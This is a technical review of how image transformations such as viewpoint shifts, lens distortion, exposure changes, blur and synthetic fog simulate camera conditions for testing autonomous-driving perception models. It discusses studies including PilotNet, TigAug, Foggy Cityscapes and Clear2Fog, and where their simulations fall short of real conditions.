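Rotated views turned out to be necessary in training. In an early test, a small wheeled robot drifted off a bicycle path after a few tens of metres. The team suspected that the network had learned to correct its position but not its heading. They added training images with every pixel shifted left or right by the same amount, each with a matching steering correction, and the robot then stayed on the path. A uniform shift only roughly approximates yaw, but it was enough to teach the network to correct its heading.

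The same method served as a simulator. A program warped each frame of a recorded drive to show what the camera would have seen if the network had been steering, fed the result to the network, and used its steering output to calculate the car's next position. If the simulated car strayed more than 1 m from the centre of the lane, the program counted an intervention and put it back. This is closed-loop testing, since each image depends on the network's earlier steering. On a real drive in New Jersey, the trained network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

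### When a network learns from the distortions

In mid-2019, PilotNet, as NVIDIA now called the system, kept scoring higher in the simulator while its driving on real roads became less stable. Bojarski and colleagues traced the problem to the warped images. Leaning poles and other flaws show how far an image has been shifted and in which direction. Because the engineers trained and tested the network with the same kind of warping, it could infer its position from these flaws instead of from the road.

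They confirmed this with a simple test. A driver covered the same stretch of motorway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right edge, and the network then drove both recordings in the simulator. A network that relies on the road should head for the same position in the lane both times, whereas one that relies on the flaws tends to follow the human driver's path, where the picture needs no warping. The team scored this tendency from 0% for a network unaffected by the human's position to 100% for one that matches it. If the human drives 1 m to either side of the centre and the network drives 0.5 m to the same side each time, the score is 50%. Networks often scored above 50%.

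The remedy was to use the centre of the lane as the correct path, instead of the path the human drove, as in earlier versions. Human drivers wander within the lane, so the flaws no longer matched the correct answer as closely. Scores fell below 5%, and the networks drove very well on the road.

A model may do well on a sheared test image because it has learned to recognise shearing. This is most likely if developers trained it on similar images. Better geometry may not remove the risk entirely, because Bojarski and colleagues saw the same problem on artificial images of a perfectly flat world, in which nothing should lean. They suspect the cause is pixel-level effects too subtle for people to see. One possibility is the slight blur that warping leaves when it blends neighbouring pixels.

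Shifted views remain useful in training. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to follow a route through simulated streets. The training data included 70,000 frames with the viewpoint moved up to 1 m to the side or the heading changed by a few degrees. Without these frames, the model's score fell by 0.063 from about 0.91, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it still trained on many simulated drives. Gao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the shifted frames cover positions around every recorded moment, while the simulated drives cover only the mistakes earlier versions made.

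### Moving the camera with a depth map

With a depth map, a program does not need to assume a flat world. It can run the pinhole equations backwards, with X = u × Z/f and Y = v × Z/f, to place every pixel in space. It then moves the camera and uses the equations forwards to project the points into the new view. A lamp post 10 m away now shifts as a whole and stays upright.

comma.ai, the developer of openpilot, used this method to train a steering model, and *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) describes the method's remaining flaws. The depth maps contain errors, and a program must invent whatever the original camera could not see, such as the road behind a parked van. Reflections and headlight beams also depend on the viewing position, so night scenes look wrong. These flaws grow with distance from the original position, and in practice the method works for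 movements of less than about 4 m. As at NVIDIA, the driving model learned to infer its position from these flaws. Recorded traffic also does not react to the simulated car, for example when it swerves towards a driver in the next lane.

More recent simulators reconstruct a street in 3D from many photographs and render it from a new camera position. To test how accurate these rendered views are, Ni, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Para-Lane*, drove along three parallel lanes of the same streets, reconstructed each scene from the photographs taken in one lane, and compared the rendered views with real photographs from the other lanes. They masked out cars and pedestrians, which had moved between drives.

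The measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when two pictures match more closely. For 3D Gaussian splatting, a common reconstruction method, it was 22.99 decibels in the lane where the photographs were taken, 17.05 in the next lane and 16.26 in the lane beyond that. These scores correspond to typical pixel errors of about 18, 36 and 39 on a scale of 0 to 255. Using photographs from the lanes on both sides raised the score for the middle lane to 18.74. Small differences in light and camera alignment between drives cause some of the mismatch, so these figures overstate the rendering errors somewhat, but even a full reconstruction becomes much less accurate one lane away.

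The same comparison is much harder with moving traffic, because two cars would have to film the street from parallel lanes at the same moment. *GeoV2V* (2026) describes it as impractical to collect such video pairs on real roads and makes them in the CARLA driving simulator, with virtual cameras up to 4 m apart.

Rendered views reveal that some planners are sensitive to camera position. In *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026) compared planners on street scenes rendered as if the cameras had moved. With the cameras 1 m farther forward, the average error in the planned path rose from 0.57 to 1.57 m for DiffusionDrive and from 0.48 to 7.10 m for World4Drive. The error hardly changed for VAD (0.72 and 0.71 m). It rose from 0.60 to 0.72 m for VR-Drive, which its developers had trained on rendered views from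 many positions.

Hashimoto and colleagues then looked for the cause in a planner of their own, based on World4Drive, which had an error of 6.61 m in the same test. Like many planners that use several cameras, it receives each camera's position and angle as numbers along with the images. When they kept the altered images but restored the original camera positions, the error dropped to 0.51 m, almost the same as with unaltered images. Nearly all of the added error therefore came from the changed camera numbers. A tester who altered only the images would have concluded that this planner handles a moved camera well.

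### Lens distortion

A real lens bends light, and the picture departs from the pinhole model, usually most towards the edges. The usual description starts from the undistorted position x = X/Z and y = Y/Z. With r² = x² + y², the distorted position is

x′ = x × (1 + k₁r² + k₂r⁴)

y′ = y × (1 + k₁r² + k₂r⁴)

The constants k₁ and k₂ describe the lens, and some versions add further terms. The distortion is called radial because the multiplier depends only on r, the distance from the centre. A negative k₁ pulls the edges of the picture inwards. This barrel distortion is common in wide-angle lenses.

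With k₁ = −0.2 and k₂ = 0, a straight vertical lamp post at x = 0.5 appears curved. At camera height, r² is 0.25 and the multiplier is 0.95, so with a focal length of 1,000 pixels the post appears 475 pixels right of centre. Higher up, at y = −0.4, r² is 0.41 and the multiplier is 0.918, so the post appears 459 pixels right of centre, 16 pixels closer in than at camera height. The same shift occurs lower down, at y = 0.4.

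An affine transformation cannot bend straight lines, as lens distortion does. Combining several affine transformations only produces another one, so the combinations DeepTest searches cannot bend lines either. Tian and colleagues are therefore mistaken in claiming that these transformations mimic lens distortion, whatever settings they choose. A tester can easily use the radial formula instead, since it requires no information about distance.

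The appropriate test also depends on how the image is processed before it reaches the model. PilotNet's software first removes lens distortion, so the network always receives a picture like that of a pinhole camera. The effect is visible in Bojarski and colleagues' in-car display, where the straight edges of the region the network uses look slightly curved when drawn on the uncorrected camera picture.

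For such a system, the realistic fault is an inaccurate correction. If the true k₁ is −0.20 but the software assumes −0.18, the point at x = 0.5 and y = 0.4 ends up about 7 pixels from where it should be. Applying the full distortion to an already corrected image would simulate a car whose correction had failed completely.

### Moving a single object

An affine transformation of the frame moves the road, buildings and cars together, so no object moves relative to the others. In the pinhole model, when a car 20 m ahead moves 1 m to the right, it shifts by 50 pixels in the image and everything else stays where it is. To simulate this movement, a program has to cut out the car, fill the hole with a plausible background, and paste the car into its new position.

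If the distance changes too, the program also has to rescale the car. A car 10 m away appears twice as large as one 20 m away. With a camera 1.5 m above a flat road, its tyres touch the ground 150 pixels below the horizon instead of 75. The program must also move the shadow with the car. A large movement to the side would expose a part of the car that the photograph does not show.

Traffic lights are an easier case because they are small and fairly flat. TigAug, the tool that Lu and colleagues built to test traffic-light detectors, cuts out the labelled box around a light, fills the gap with Adobe Photoshop's content-aware tool, and blends the light into the picture at its new position. It then updates the label to match. The tool makes five kinds of edit:

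- **Moving:** the light shifts sideways by the width of its own box.
- **Adding:** the program pastes in copies and leaves the originals in place.
- **Rotating:** a vertical light becomes horizontal or the reverse, with red always at the top or left.
- **Recolouring:** red becomes green and green becomes red.
- **Scaling:** the program adds a border of invented scenery and shrinks the enlarged picture to the original size.

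The rule for moving a light is more geometrically accurate than it may seem. A light's box shrinks with distance at the same rate as parallax, so one box width always represents the same real distance, the width of the light. The light stays the same distance from the camera, so it does not need rescaling. Lu and colleagues chose a small movement to keep the light on its post.

Scaling is less accurate. It is meant to show the scene from farther away, but it shrinks everything equally, which is closer to the effect of a wider lens. Adding 320 pixels to the width and 180 to the height of a 1,280 × 720 frame reduces all objects to 80% of their size. If the car actually backed up 5 m, a light 20 m ahead would shrink to 80% of its size, but a building 100 m ahead would shrink only to 95%.

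Lu and colleagues tested four detectors on two sets of traffic-light photographs. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the lights, places boxes around them accurately and raises fewer false alarms. The score fell by an average of 39.8% across TigAug's twelve transformations, which include weather and camera effects. The five edits to the lights themselves lowered it by an average of 36.5%, ranging from 17.1% for scaling to 63.9% for rotating. On photographs from California, rotating the lights cut the score of one detector, YOLOX, from 0.624 to 0.160.

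The large drop for rotation probably happened more because rotated lights were unfamiliar to the detectors than because they are hard to detect. After Lu and colleagues added rotated lights to the training data, scores on rotated test images from California roughly tripled. That may partly be because the detectors learned what a pasted light looks like, as NVIDIA's network learned from warped images. But retraining left scores on the unaltered photographs about the same.

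Pasting also leaves visible traces. Two graduate students, with a third helping to settle early disagreements, judged an average of 27.9% of the edited Californian images unnatural across the twelve transformations. The share was below 10% for scaling but between 32% and 56% for the other four edits to the lights. The main reason was that the labelled boxes were too large, so the program cut out some background along with the light. Once Lu and colleagues removed the unnatural images, the original detectors' scores fell less, which suggests that poor editing, rather than the position of the lights, caused some of the measured loss.

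## Simulating darkness, exposure, poor focus and motion blur

Darkness, bad exposure and blur change how much light reaches each part of a camera's sensor. Transformations that imitate them alter a photograph the camera has already processed, so it helps to know what that processing does.

### From light to stored pixel

A lens focuses light from the scene onto a sensor, where each pixel converts light into electrons for as long as the exposure lasts. The number of electrons is proportional to the light until the pixel is full. The electronics amplify this signal and turn it into a number, adding some noise of their own. The camera's software then corrects for the tint of the light (white balance) and applies a tone curve, which gives dark tones more of the range from 0 to 255 than their share of the light. Leaving out colour,

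stored value = T(clip(g × (t × A × L + noise)))

where L is the brightness of the scene, A the area of the lens opening, t the exposure time and g the amplification, or gain (the ISO setting on a camera). Clip cuts off values above the maximum, and T is the tone curve.

A camera can compensate for a dim scene in three ways, and *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) describes the side effect of each. More gain adds noise, a wider aperture keeps a smaller range of distances in focus, and a longer exposure blurs moving objects. At dusk, a camera with automatic exposure may therefore produce pictures of normal brightness that are noisier and more blurred. For night drives in *DRIVE-C*, a collection of driving clips with simulated camera faults, Aher (2026) used an exposure of 1/40 second and ISO 1600. The aperture was fixed, so only exposure time and gain could be adjusted.

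### Why adding a constant does not change the exposure

Doubling the exposure time doubles the light collected from every part of the scene. Adding a constant to the stored values, which have already passed through the tone curve, is equivalent to multiplying the light by different amounts in different parts of the image. With a simple curve, T(x) = 255 × x^(1/2.2), where x is the light as a fraction of the maximum, adding 50 to the lane line from earlier raises the asphalt from 60 to 110 and the paint from 200 to 250. This corresponds to 3.8 times as much light from the asphalt but only 1.6 times as much from the paint, which no single exposure setting could produce.

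Darkening makes the mismatch worse. Halving the exposure would lower the asphalt's pixel value to 44 and the paint's to 146. Subtracting 54 from every pixel also lowers the paint to 146, but it lowers the asphalt to 6, as if the asphalt had received about 1/160 of the light.

On this curve, changing the exposure multiplies every stored value by the same number, so DeepTest's contrast setting imitates exposure better than its brightness setting does. The contrast range of 1.2 to 3.0 corresponds to 1.5 to 11 times as much light. This is an approximation, because real tone curves are more complicated and some cameras adapt them to each scene. Aher also models overexposure and underexposure as a change of gain, with clipped highlights in overexposed images and lost shadow detail in underexposed ones.

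Darkening an image by multiplying its pixel values cannot recover detail lost to clipping. A pure white sky turns flat grey, even where a shorter exposure would have shown clouds. One alternative is to change the settings of a real camera. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) presents 202,000 pictures taken in a studio with the lights on or off and with different ISO values, shutter speeds and lens openings. It warns that a model's robustness to digital alterations may not carry over to such pictures. The best setting may depend on the model. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) describes a system that photographs a scene at several settings and picks the image that best suits a particular network. The extra shots take time, which is a drawback in a moving car.

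### Why a darkened photograph is not a night scene

A darkened daytime photograph has less noise than a real photograph taken in low light. Because light arrives in separate photons, a pixel that collects N electrons on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. The variation is 100 electrons, or 1%, when N is 10,000, and 10 electrons, or 10%, when N is 100. A program that dims a daytime image to a hundredth of its brightness therefore leaves a 10,000-electron pixel with 1% noise, when a real exposure in that light would have 10%.

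Dimming a daytime image also leaves the light coming from the wrong places. The sky is usually the brightest part of the image by day and remains so after dimming, but at night it is among the darkest. A white van and a patch of sky with the same pixel value need opposite treatment so, as with fog, pixel values alone are not enough to simulate the change. At night, headlights illuminate the nearby road but fade quickly with distance, so a pedestrian 60 m away receives about a ninth as much light as one 20 m away. Reflective signs shine back at the driver, lamps cause glare, and shadows point away from the lamps instead of the sun. Colours fade into noise or take on the tint of the nearest lamp.

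*Day-to-Night Image Synthesis for Training Nighttime Neural ISPs* (Punnappurath, Abuolaim and colleagues, 2022) fixes several of these problems by working on raw sensor data, before the tone curve is applied. Its program removes the tint of daylight and multiplies the image by a factor based on the brightness of real night photographs. It then adds five to seven patches of light, in colours measured under real lamps, and noise that grows with the signal. Networks trained on these images to process night photographs on a phone were more accurate than networks trained on dimmed daytime images. With 5% to 10% real data added, they came close to networks trained only on real night images. But the program places the light at random, so a pool of lamplight can land in the sky. That may be acceptable for learning colour and noise, but a driving model needs the light to fall on the right objects.

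To add artificial light to a street scene realistically, a program needs the positions of the lamps and the shape of the street. *Sun Off, Lights On* (Tzevelekakis, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the depth and materials of a daytime scene and builds a 3D model of it. A second network finds objects that could emit light at night, in 16 categories such as street lamps and headlights. The program switches them on at random, treating a car's two headlights as a pair, and traces the light through the scene. Segmentation models adapted to night with these images did better on the real night photographs in ACDC than models adapted with images from rival methods, including a diffusion model. This is evidence that the images are useful for training, but it doesn't show that a model fails on them where it would fail at night. The material estimates are a weak point because the network that produces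 them was trained on indoor scenes. *NPSim* (2025) takes a similar approach, rebuilding the scene as a mesh and relighting it.

Many testers use a learned image translator instead. Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) use a network to turn day into night in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, a tool for testing software that tracks a camera's position. They note that the result may flicker because the network converts each frame without using its output for the previous one.

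### Poor focus and Gaussian blur

When a lens is out of focus, each point of light spreads into a disc, the shape of the lens opening. The matching kernel is therefore a disc of equal weights. Its diameter in pixels is approximately

c = f × D × |1/Z − 1/s|

where f is the focal length in pixels, D the diameter of the lens opening, s the distance at which the lens is focused and Z the distance to the object, all three in metres.

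Suppose a car's camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an opening of 3 mm, and its focus has slipped to 1 m. An object 10 m away spreads over 2.7 pixels and one 100 m away over 3.0, so blurring the whole image with one disc is quite accurate for everything on the road. If the same camera is focused on the far distance, an object at 10 m spreads over only 0.3 pixels. The blurred backgrounds of portrait photography need a much wider opening, so depth matters less for poor focus in this kind of camera than for fog.

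A Gaussian kernel, whose weights fade gradually from the centre, approximates the combined effect of many small, independent blurs, such as those from minor lens flaws, vibration and resizing. It does so for the same reason that the sum of many random errors follows a bell curve. It does not exactly match any single fault. For example, a distant headlight becomes a flat disc in an unfocused picture but a soft glow after Gaussian blur. DeepTest has no disc or motion kernel, and its averaging filter spreads a point into a square, which an ordinary round lens opening does not produce.

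### Motion blur from turning and from driving forward

If the image slides across the sensor during the exposure, each point becomes a streak. The usual kernel is a line of equal weights, as long as the distance the image moved. A car turning at a junction might rotate at 20 degrees per second. In an exposure of 10 milliseconds it turns 0.2 degrees, or 0.0035 radians, and with a focal length of 1,000 pixels the streak near the centre of the image is

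1,000 × 0.0035 = 3.5 pixels

TigAug, the traffic-light tool, uses a motion-blur kernel of 15 by 15 pixels. If the streak spans the kernel's full width, the same camera would have to turn at about 86 degrees per second to produce it, or keep its shutter open for 43 milliseconds during the junction turn. At Aher's night setting of 25 milliseconds, the junction turn produces a streak of about 9 pixels.

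Mammen and colleagues blurred their images even more, smearing each point into a horizontal line 15 to 34 pixels long. On questions about objects in street scenes, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 44.2% for Alpamayo-1.5 and from 42.1% to 41.5% for Qwen3.5-9B. It rose slightly for DriveFusionQA, which was trained to answer driving questions. With a camera like the one above, blur this long would require a very fast turn or a long exposure, so these results probably overstate the effect of ordinary daytime cornering.

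A car mostly drives forward, and then a line kernel is wrong in a more basic way. The point the car is heading for stays still in the image and everything else moves outwards from it. If the car travels a distance d during the exposure, a stationary object at distance Z that appears r pixels from that point leaves a streak of about

r × d/Z pixels

At 30 metres per second, the camera moves d = 0.3 m during a 10-millisecond exposure. At r = 500 pixels from the heading point, a parked car 10 m ahead blurs by 15 pixels and a building 50 m ahead by 3. A sign close to the heading point hardly blurs. A car in the next lane travelling at the same speed stays sharp because it doesn't move relative to the camera. A single horizontal kernel blurs all of these equally, and most of them in the wrong direction.

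Zoom blur, one of the standard corruptions, averages progressively enlarged copies of the image, so its streaks point outwards and lengthen with distance from the image centre. However, it treats everything in the scene as equally far away. These simpler versions are still in use. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) takes its camera tests from PerturbationDrive, including defocus, motion, zoom and Gaussian blur at five severity levels.

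### Blur computed from a depth map

Kar, Yeo and colleagues, in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which use the shape of the scene. For motion blur, their program uses the depth map to render views from several points along a short camera path and combines them, so nearby objects smear more than distant ones. For poor focus, it divides the scene into layers by distance and blurs each by a different amount. They applied the corruptions to about 16,000 indoor photographs. Where a corruption had a 2D counterpart, they adjusted the two so that the altered images were about equally similar to the originals. This kept differences in results from simply reflecting stronger blur.

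To check realism, they compared their focus blur with the output of Adobe After Effects, a commercial effects program, on 200 images. A network that estimates surface orientation made similar errors on both versions, with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation was weaker for ordinary defocus blur. But the reference images were also simulated, so the comparison shows agreement with a more resource-intensive simulation, not with a real lens.

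Most driving photographs come without measured depth, so Kar and colleagues repeated three corruptions with depth maps that a network had estimated from the image. The resulting errors correlated with those from true depth at 0.90 for near focus, 0.69 for far focus and 0.78 for fog. Adding the depth-based corruptions to training on the flat ones cut the error on the After Effects images by about a quarter, but slightly raised it on a set of ordinary photographs.

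The severity levels still had no physical units. Hefny and colleagues supplied them for forward motion with a tool that takes a speed and an exposure time, calculates how far the camera moves, and uses a depth map to calculate a separate streak for every pixel. They combined this blur with simulated rain and measured how far three tracking programs strayed from the true path. At the highest level, adding blur to the rain raised the error from 0.17 to 0.36 m for one program, from 1.35 to 3.51 m for another and from 0.79 to 8.19 m for the third.

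That level assumes a speed of 120 km/h and an exposure of 100 milliseconds, during which the car travels 3.3 m. Even the mildest level uses an exposure of 33 milliseconds, longer than Aher's night setting. The tool also assumes that nothing in the scene moves, so it would blur a car travelling at the same speed in the next lane as if it were parked.

### Noise and blur modelled on a car's camera

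Kamann and Rother (2020), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Respect to Common Corruptions*, used most of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions, although in an earlier version, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, they called the realism of those corruptions "rather lacking". They added a blur modelled on the camera's lens, which they computed with lens-design software for a typical front-facing car camera with a 90-degree view. The blur kernel changes across the image, with stronger blur towards the edges.

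Their noise model adds grey and coloured noise before applying a simplified tone curve, which makes dark areas noisier. As printed, the formula makes the noise in a black pixel only about twice as strong as in a white one, and it leaves out the increase in photon noise with brighter light.

Kamann and Rother trained segmentation models on unaltered Cityscapes images and tested them on altered ones. These are four of their models, with mIoU in percent, averaged over severity levels:

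| Model | Unaltered | Gaussian blur | Lens blur | Gaussian noise | Camera noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 49.1 | 70.5 | 6.4 | 26.9 |
| Xception-71 | 78.6 | 60.4 | 76.4 | 14.9 | 50.2 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 53.9 | 76.9 | 11.0 | 32.4 |
| FCN8s-VGG16 | 66.7 | 34.1 | 61.4 | 6.7 | 18.8 |

Most models lost only about two points to the lens blur, mainly on distant objects, and far more to Gaussian blur. Kamann and Rother did not match the strength of the two blurs, so the lens blur may do less damage simply because a decent lens blurs very little. This also suggests that the standard severity levels go well beyond what a properly working camera produces.

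The models' design also mattered. Some use kernels with gaps, which skip a pixel's immediate neighbours. Without the gaps, one model lost a further 3.8 points under defocus. Kamann and Rother argue that neighbouring pixels in a blurred image are nearly identical, so a kernel gathers more information from pixels farther away.

A later benchmark, *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023), removed the difference in strength by matching each realistic lens kernel to a disc kernel of similar overall effect. The lens kernels have varied shapes and differ between red, green and blue. Image classifiers performed better on some of them than on others, so the shape of the blur matters as well as the amount. Blur also does not always grow steadily from the centre of the image. *Towards Blind Lens Aberration Correction via Large LensLib Pre-training* (2025) simulates many lens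 designs by applying a different kernel to each patch of the image, and some of these lenses produce fairly strong blur in the middle too.

### Windscreens

A car's camera usually looks through a windscreen, whose curved glass acts as a weak extra lens, so a model trained on pictures from one car may receive slightly different pictures in another. Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*, simulated this effect by describing how the glass deforms a flat wave of light. They kept three components of the deformation: defocus and two forms of astigmatism, which blurs lines in some directions more than others. A Fourier transform converts the deformed wave into a blur kernel. The predicted loss of sharpness agreed well with measurements of a real windscreen sample.

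They tested two networks, one of them trained on photographs from a roof-mounted camera, which contain no windscreen blur. Defocus harmed segmentation more than astigmatism did. The industry commonly specifies windscreens by their refractive power or by the contrast that remains at one chosen level of fine detail, but neither measure reliably predicted a network's mIoU. The Strehl ratio, which compares the peak brightness of a blurred point of light with the peak a perfect lens would give, predicted it much better. They tried each simulated windscreen on only 20 or 40 images, and the simulation applies to telephoto cameras.

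As the blur increased, the roof-camera network's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became more overconfident. A windscreen's optical flaws also change with ageing, heating and stone chips. *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024) proposes a correction that uses a description of the current flaws to keep a network's confidence in line with its accuracy. To capture the changing flaws and the overconfidence, a test would need to vary its blur kernel and measure confidence as well as accuracy.

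## Simulating fog and rain

Most of the errors that DeepTest found came from artificial fog and rain. At the settings they analyse in most detail, Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 steering errors across the three models, including 4,448 on fog images and 741 on rain images. Rambo alone made 4,112 of the fog errors. These counts are not strictly comparable with those for brightness, blur and the affine changes, because Tian and colleagues left out settings of those transformations that raised a model's average error too far, but did not apply that filter to fog and rain. Still, more than four-fifths of the reported errors depend on how well these two effects imitate real weather.

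### Fog and rain as overlays

The simplest way to add fog is to blend the photograph with a pale layer. If k is the opacity of the layer, from 0 to 1, and W is its brightness, each pixel becomes

new value = (1 − k) × old value + k × W

Blending an image with a uniform haze layer at an opacity of k = 0.4 reduces the difference between any two pixels to 60% of its original value, whether they show a kerb 5 m away or a bridge 200 m away. A textured layer varies the haze across the image. The fog in Hendrycks and Dietterich's set of corruptions, for example, is a random, cloud-like pattern added without a depth map, so its thick patches fall on near and distant objects alike. Rain overlays use a layer of light streaks instead of haze. The streaks are equally strong over near and distant objects, and the road still looks dry.

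An even haze may affect Rambo especially badly, because Rambo works on the differences between consecutive frames. If the haze is the same in every frame, the added term k × W cancels out and all the differences shrink by the same factor. Real fog would also shrink the differences, but it would shrink them least for the nearby road, which changes most from frame to frame.

Tian and colleagues also retrained Epoch on two-thirds of their fog and rain images and tested it on the rest. Its MSE fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 on rain. But the test images contained the same artificial weather as the training images, so Epoch may only have learned to handle these overlays.

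### The physical model of fog

Fog droplets deflect some of the light travelling from a distant car to the camera, which dims the car. They also deflect daylight from other directions into the camera, which covers the car with a pale veil. In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool applied the standard formula for these two effects to driving photographs:

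I = J × t + A × (1 − t)

t = e^(−βd)

- I is the pixel's value in fog, and J is its value in the clear image.
- t is the transmission, the share of the surface's light that reaches the camera.
- A is the atmospheric light, the brightness and colour of fog so deep that nothing shows through it.
- d is the distance from the camera to the surface, in metres.
- β is the attenuation coefficient, which is larger in thicker fog.

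Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 0.05. This distance is −ln(0.05)/β, or about 3/β. Fog by definition has a visibility below 1 km, so β is at least 0.003 per metre.

A visibility of 150 m corresponds to a β of about 0.02. Suppose the atmospheric light is 220, and take the asphalt (60) and lane paint (200) from the earlier example, which differ by 140 in clear weather:

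| Distance | Transmission | Asphalt | Paint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 67% | 113 | 207 | 94 |
| 100 m | 14% | 198 | 217 | 19 |

Subtracting one pixel from the other cancels the atmospheric light, so the contrast that remains is the original contrast multiplied by the transmission. A uniform overlay cannot reproduce both rows. If it is correct at 20 m, the paint at 100 m has five times the contrast it should, and an overlay that is correct at 100 m nearly erases the lane line in front of the car.

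Unlike the usual severity levels, the formula also lets a tester state the intended visibility in metres.

The formula describes light, but Sakaridis and colleagues apply it to stored pixel values, which have already passed through the camera's tone curve. This makes the fog too weak for its stated visibility. With the simple curve from the section on exposure, applying the formula to the light itself would raise the asphalt at 20 m to 140 instead of 113. The paint would differ from the asphalt by 67 instead of 94 at 20 m, and by 11 instead of 19 at 100 m.

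### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, β is the same everywhere, but real fog drifts in banks and can be thicker near the ground. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, review several programs that address this. Some vary the fog's density with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern, and one also makes it depend on height. Another calculates how light scatters in different directions, but needs much more memory and time.

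The atmospheric light is also the same across the whole image, which is reasonable only by day. At night, street lamps and headlights light up the droplets around them, giving each lamp a glow that fades outwards. To add this glow, a program needs the position and brightness of every lamp, including any just outside the frame.

Errors in the depth map cause errors in the fog. If the map places a car at 60 m when it is really 20 m away, the program lets through 30% of the car's light instead of 67%. These errors are most visible at the edges of objects, where the true distance changes abruptly.

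### Foggy Cityscapes

Sakaridis and colleagues used the formula to make Foggy Cityscapes, a foggy version of the Cityscapes photographs. Cityscapes includes pairs of pictures taken by two cameras side by side, and a program had estimated depth from how far objects shifted between the two pictures. The depth maps had large holes and many errors.

To repair them, Sakaridis and colleagues first discarded depth values wherever the colours in the two pictures did not match. They then divided each photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fitted a flat surface to every patch with enough reliable values. They gave each remaining patch the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour. Finally, they filtered the transmission to smooth it without blurring it across object outlines.

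Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the 550 of 3,475 finely labelled photographs that had an overcast sky and for which the program had taken the atmospheric light from a sky pixel. Sunny photographs contain sharp shadows and strong contrast, which the formula fades but does not remove, so the result looks unlike real fog. They made five foggy versions of each selected photograph, with visibility ranging from 600 m down to 50 m.

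They then took a segmentation model trained on clear Cityscapes images, fine-tuned it on 498 of the foggy ones, and tested it on 101 real photographs of foggy roads. With training fog at a visibility of 300 m, the mIoU rose from 34.9% to 37.8%. When they filled the holes in the depth maps by copying the nearest value, the mIoU reached only 36.2%, so more than half of the gain depended on careful depth repair. Thicker training fog, with a visibility of 150 m, also helped less (36.1%).

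The gain also depended on the training procedure. Sakaridis and colleagues got their best result by gradually lowering the learning rate, which sets how much a network changes at each training step. With a constant rate, training on the same foggy images gave an mIoU of 34.4%, slightly below that of the original model.

Researchers then looked for better training images. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2018) describes a new fog simulator and a method that adapts a model in stages, from light artificial fog to dense real fog, using thousands of unlabeled photographs of real fog. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (Hahner, Dai and colleagues, 2019) instead used 25,000 street scenes made entirely with computer graphics. Models trained on these scenes did better on real fog than earlier approaches, and adding the earlier data improved results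 further. One likely advantage is that computer graphics come with exact depth maps.

### Clear2Fog

Clear2Fog, the program that Mohamed and Huang introduced in May 2026, uses the same formula but obtains the depth and the atmospheric light differently. It can also add matching fog to the readings of a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance.

It gets depth from Depth Pro, a network that estimates distances from a single photograph. Mohamed and Huang compared this with Marigold-DC, a network that fills the gaps between lidar readings. Within 120 m, Marigold-DC was more accurate, with a root mean squared error of 1.9 m, compared with 3.9 m for Depth Pro. But a lidar receives no reflection from the sky, and in one example Marigold-DC placed the sky 40 to 50 m away. In fog with a visibility of 150 m, about 40% of the sky's colour would then show through, leaving a patch of blue above a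 foggy street.

Depth Pro's distance estimates for the sky in the same picture ranged from 2,224 to 10,000 m. This range is harmless because almost no light gets through the fog from either distance. Its errors closer to the car average about 15%, which at 50 m would change the transmission only from 37% to 32%.

The program takes the atmospheric light from a pixel more than 1,000 m away, so that it cannot pick a white building. A clear sky would make the fog blue, but real fog looks grey or white because its droplets are large enough to scatter all colours about equally. The program therefore uses the chosen pixel's brightness as the value for red, green and blue. It also limits this value to between 0.64 and 0.86 of the maximum, a range that Mohamed and Huang derived from more than 2,000 photographs of real daytime fog.

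In a test of the fog's appearance, 22 people compared Clear2Fog images with images from Multifog KITTI, an earlier set of artificial fog images. They preferred Clear2Fog in 92.95% of 440 paired judgements. The new steps evidently remove flaws that people notice. But both images in each pair were artificial, so the result does not show how close either is to real fog.

Mohamed and Huang then tested whether variety in the fog can make up for a smaller training set. They added fog to 270,000 photographs from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of recorded drives. One version used a single visibility of 150 m, and the other mixed five visibilities between 50 and 300 m. On test images with mixed artificial fog, an object detector trained on three-quarters of the mixed set had a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.303, against 0.305 for one trained on the whole 150 m set. Across two types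 of detector and two kinds of test fog, the difference was not statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, the detector trained on the smaller mixed set scored less than 0.01 lower. With only three training runs per setting, a modest difference would be easy to miss.

These savings apply to artificial fog. The detectors' scores on 1,140 real foggy photographs were very different:

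| Training images | mAP, artificial fog at 150 m | mAP, real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.263 | 0.065 |
| Fixed fog | 0.319 | 0.063 |
| Mixed fog | 0.319 | 0.059 |

Training on artificial fog clearly improved detection in artificial fog but not in real fog. The real photographs come from another part of the world, which probably explains much of the general drop in scores but does not explain why the advantage of training with fog disappeared. Mohamed and Huang suspect that the detectors learned features of the simulation that real fog lacks, such as errors in the depth maps. The advantage also disappeared for detectors trained on Multifog KITTI, which scored 0.060 on real fog, the same as those trained on the clear photographs that dataset was made from.

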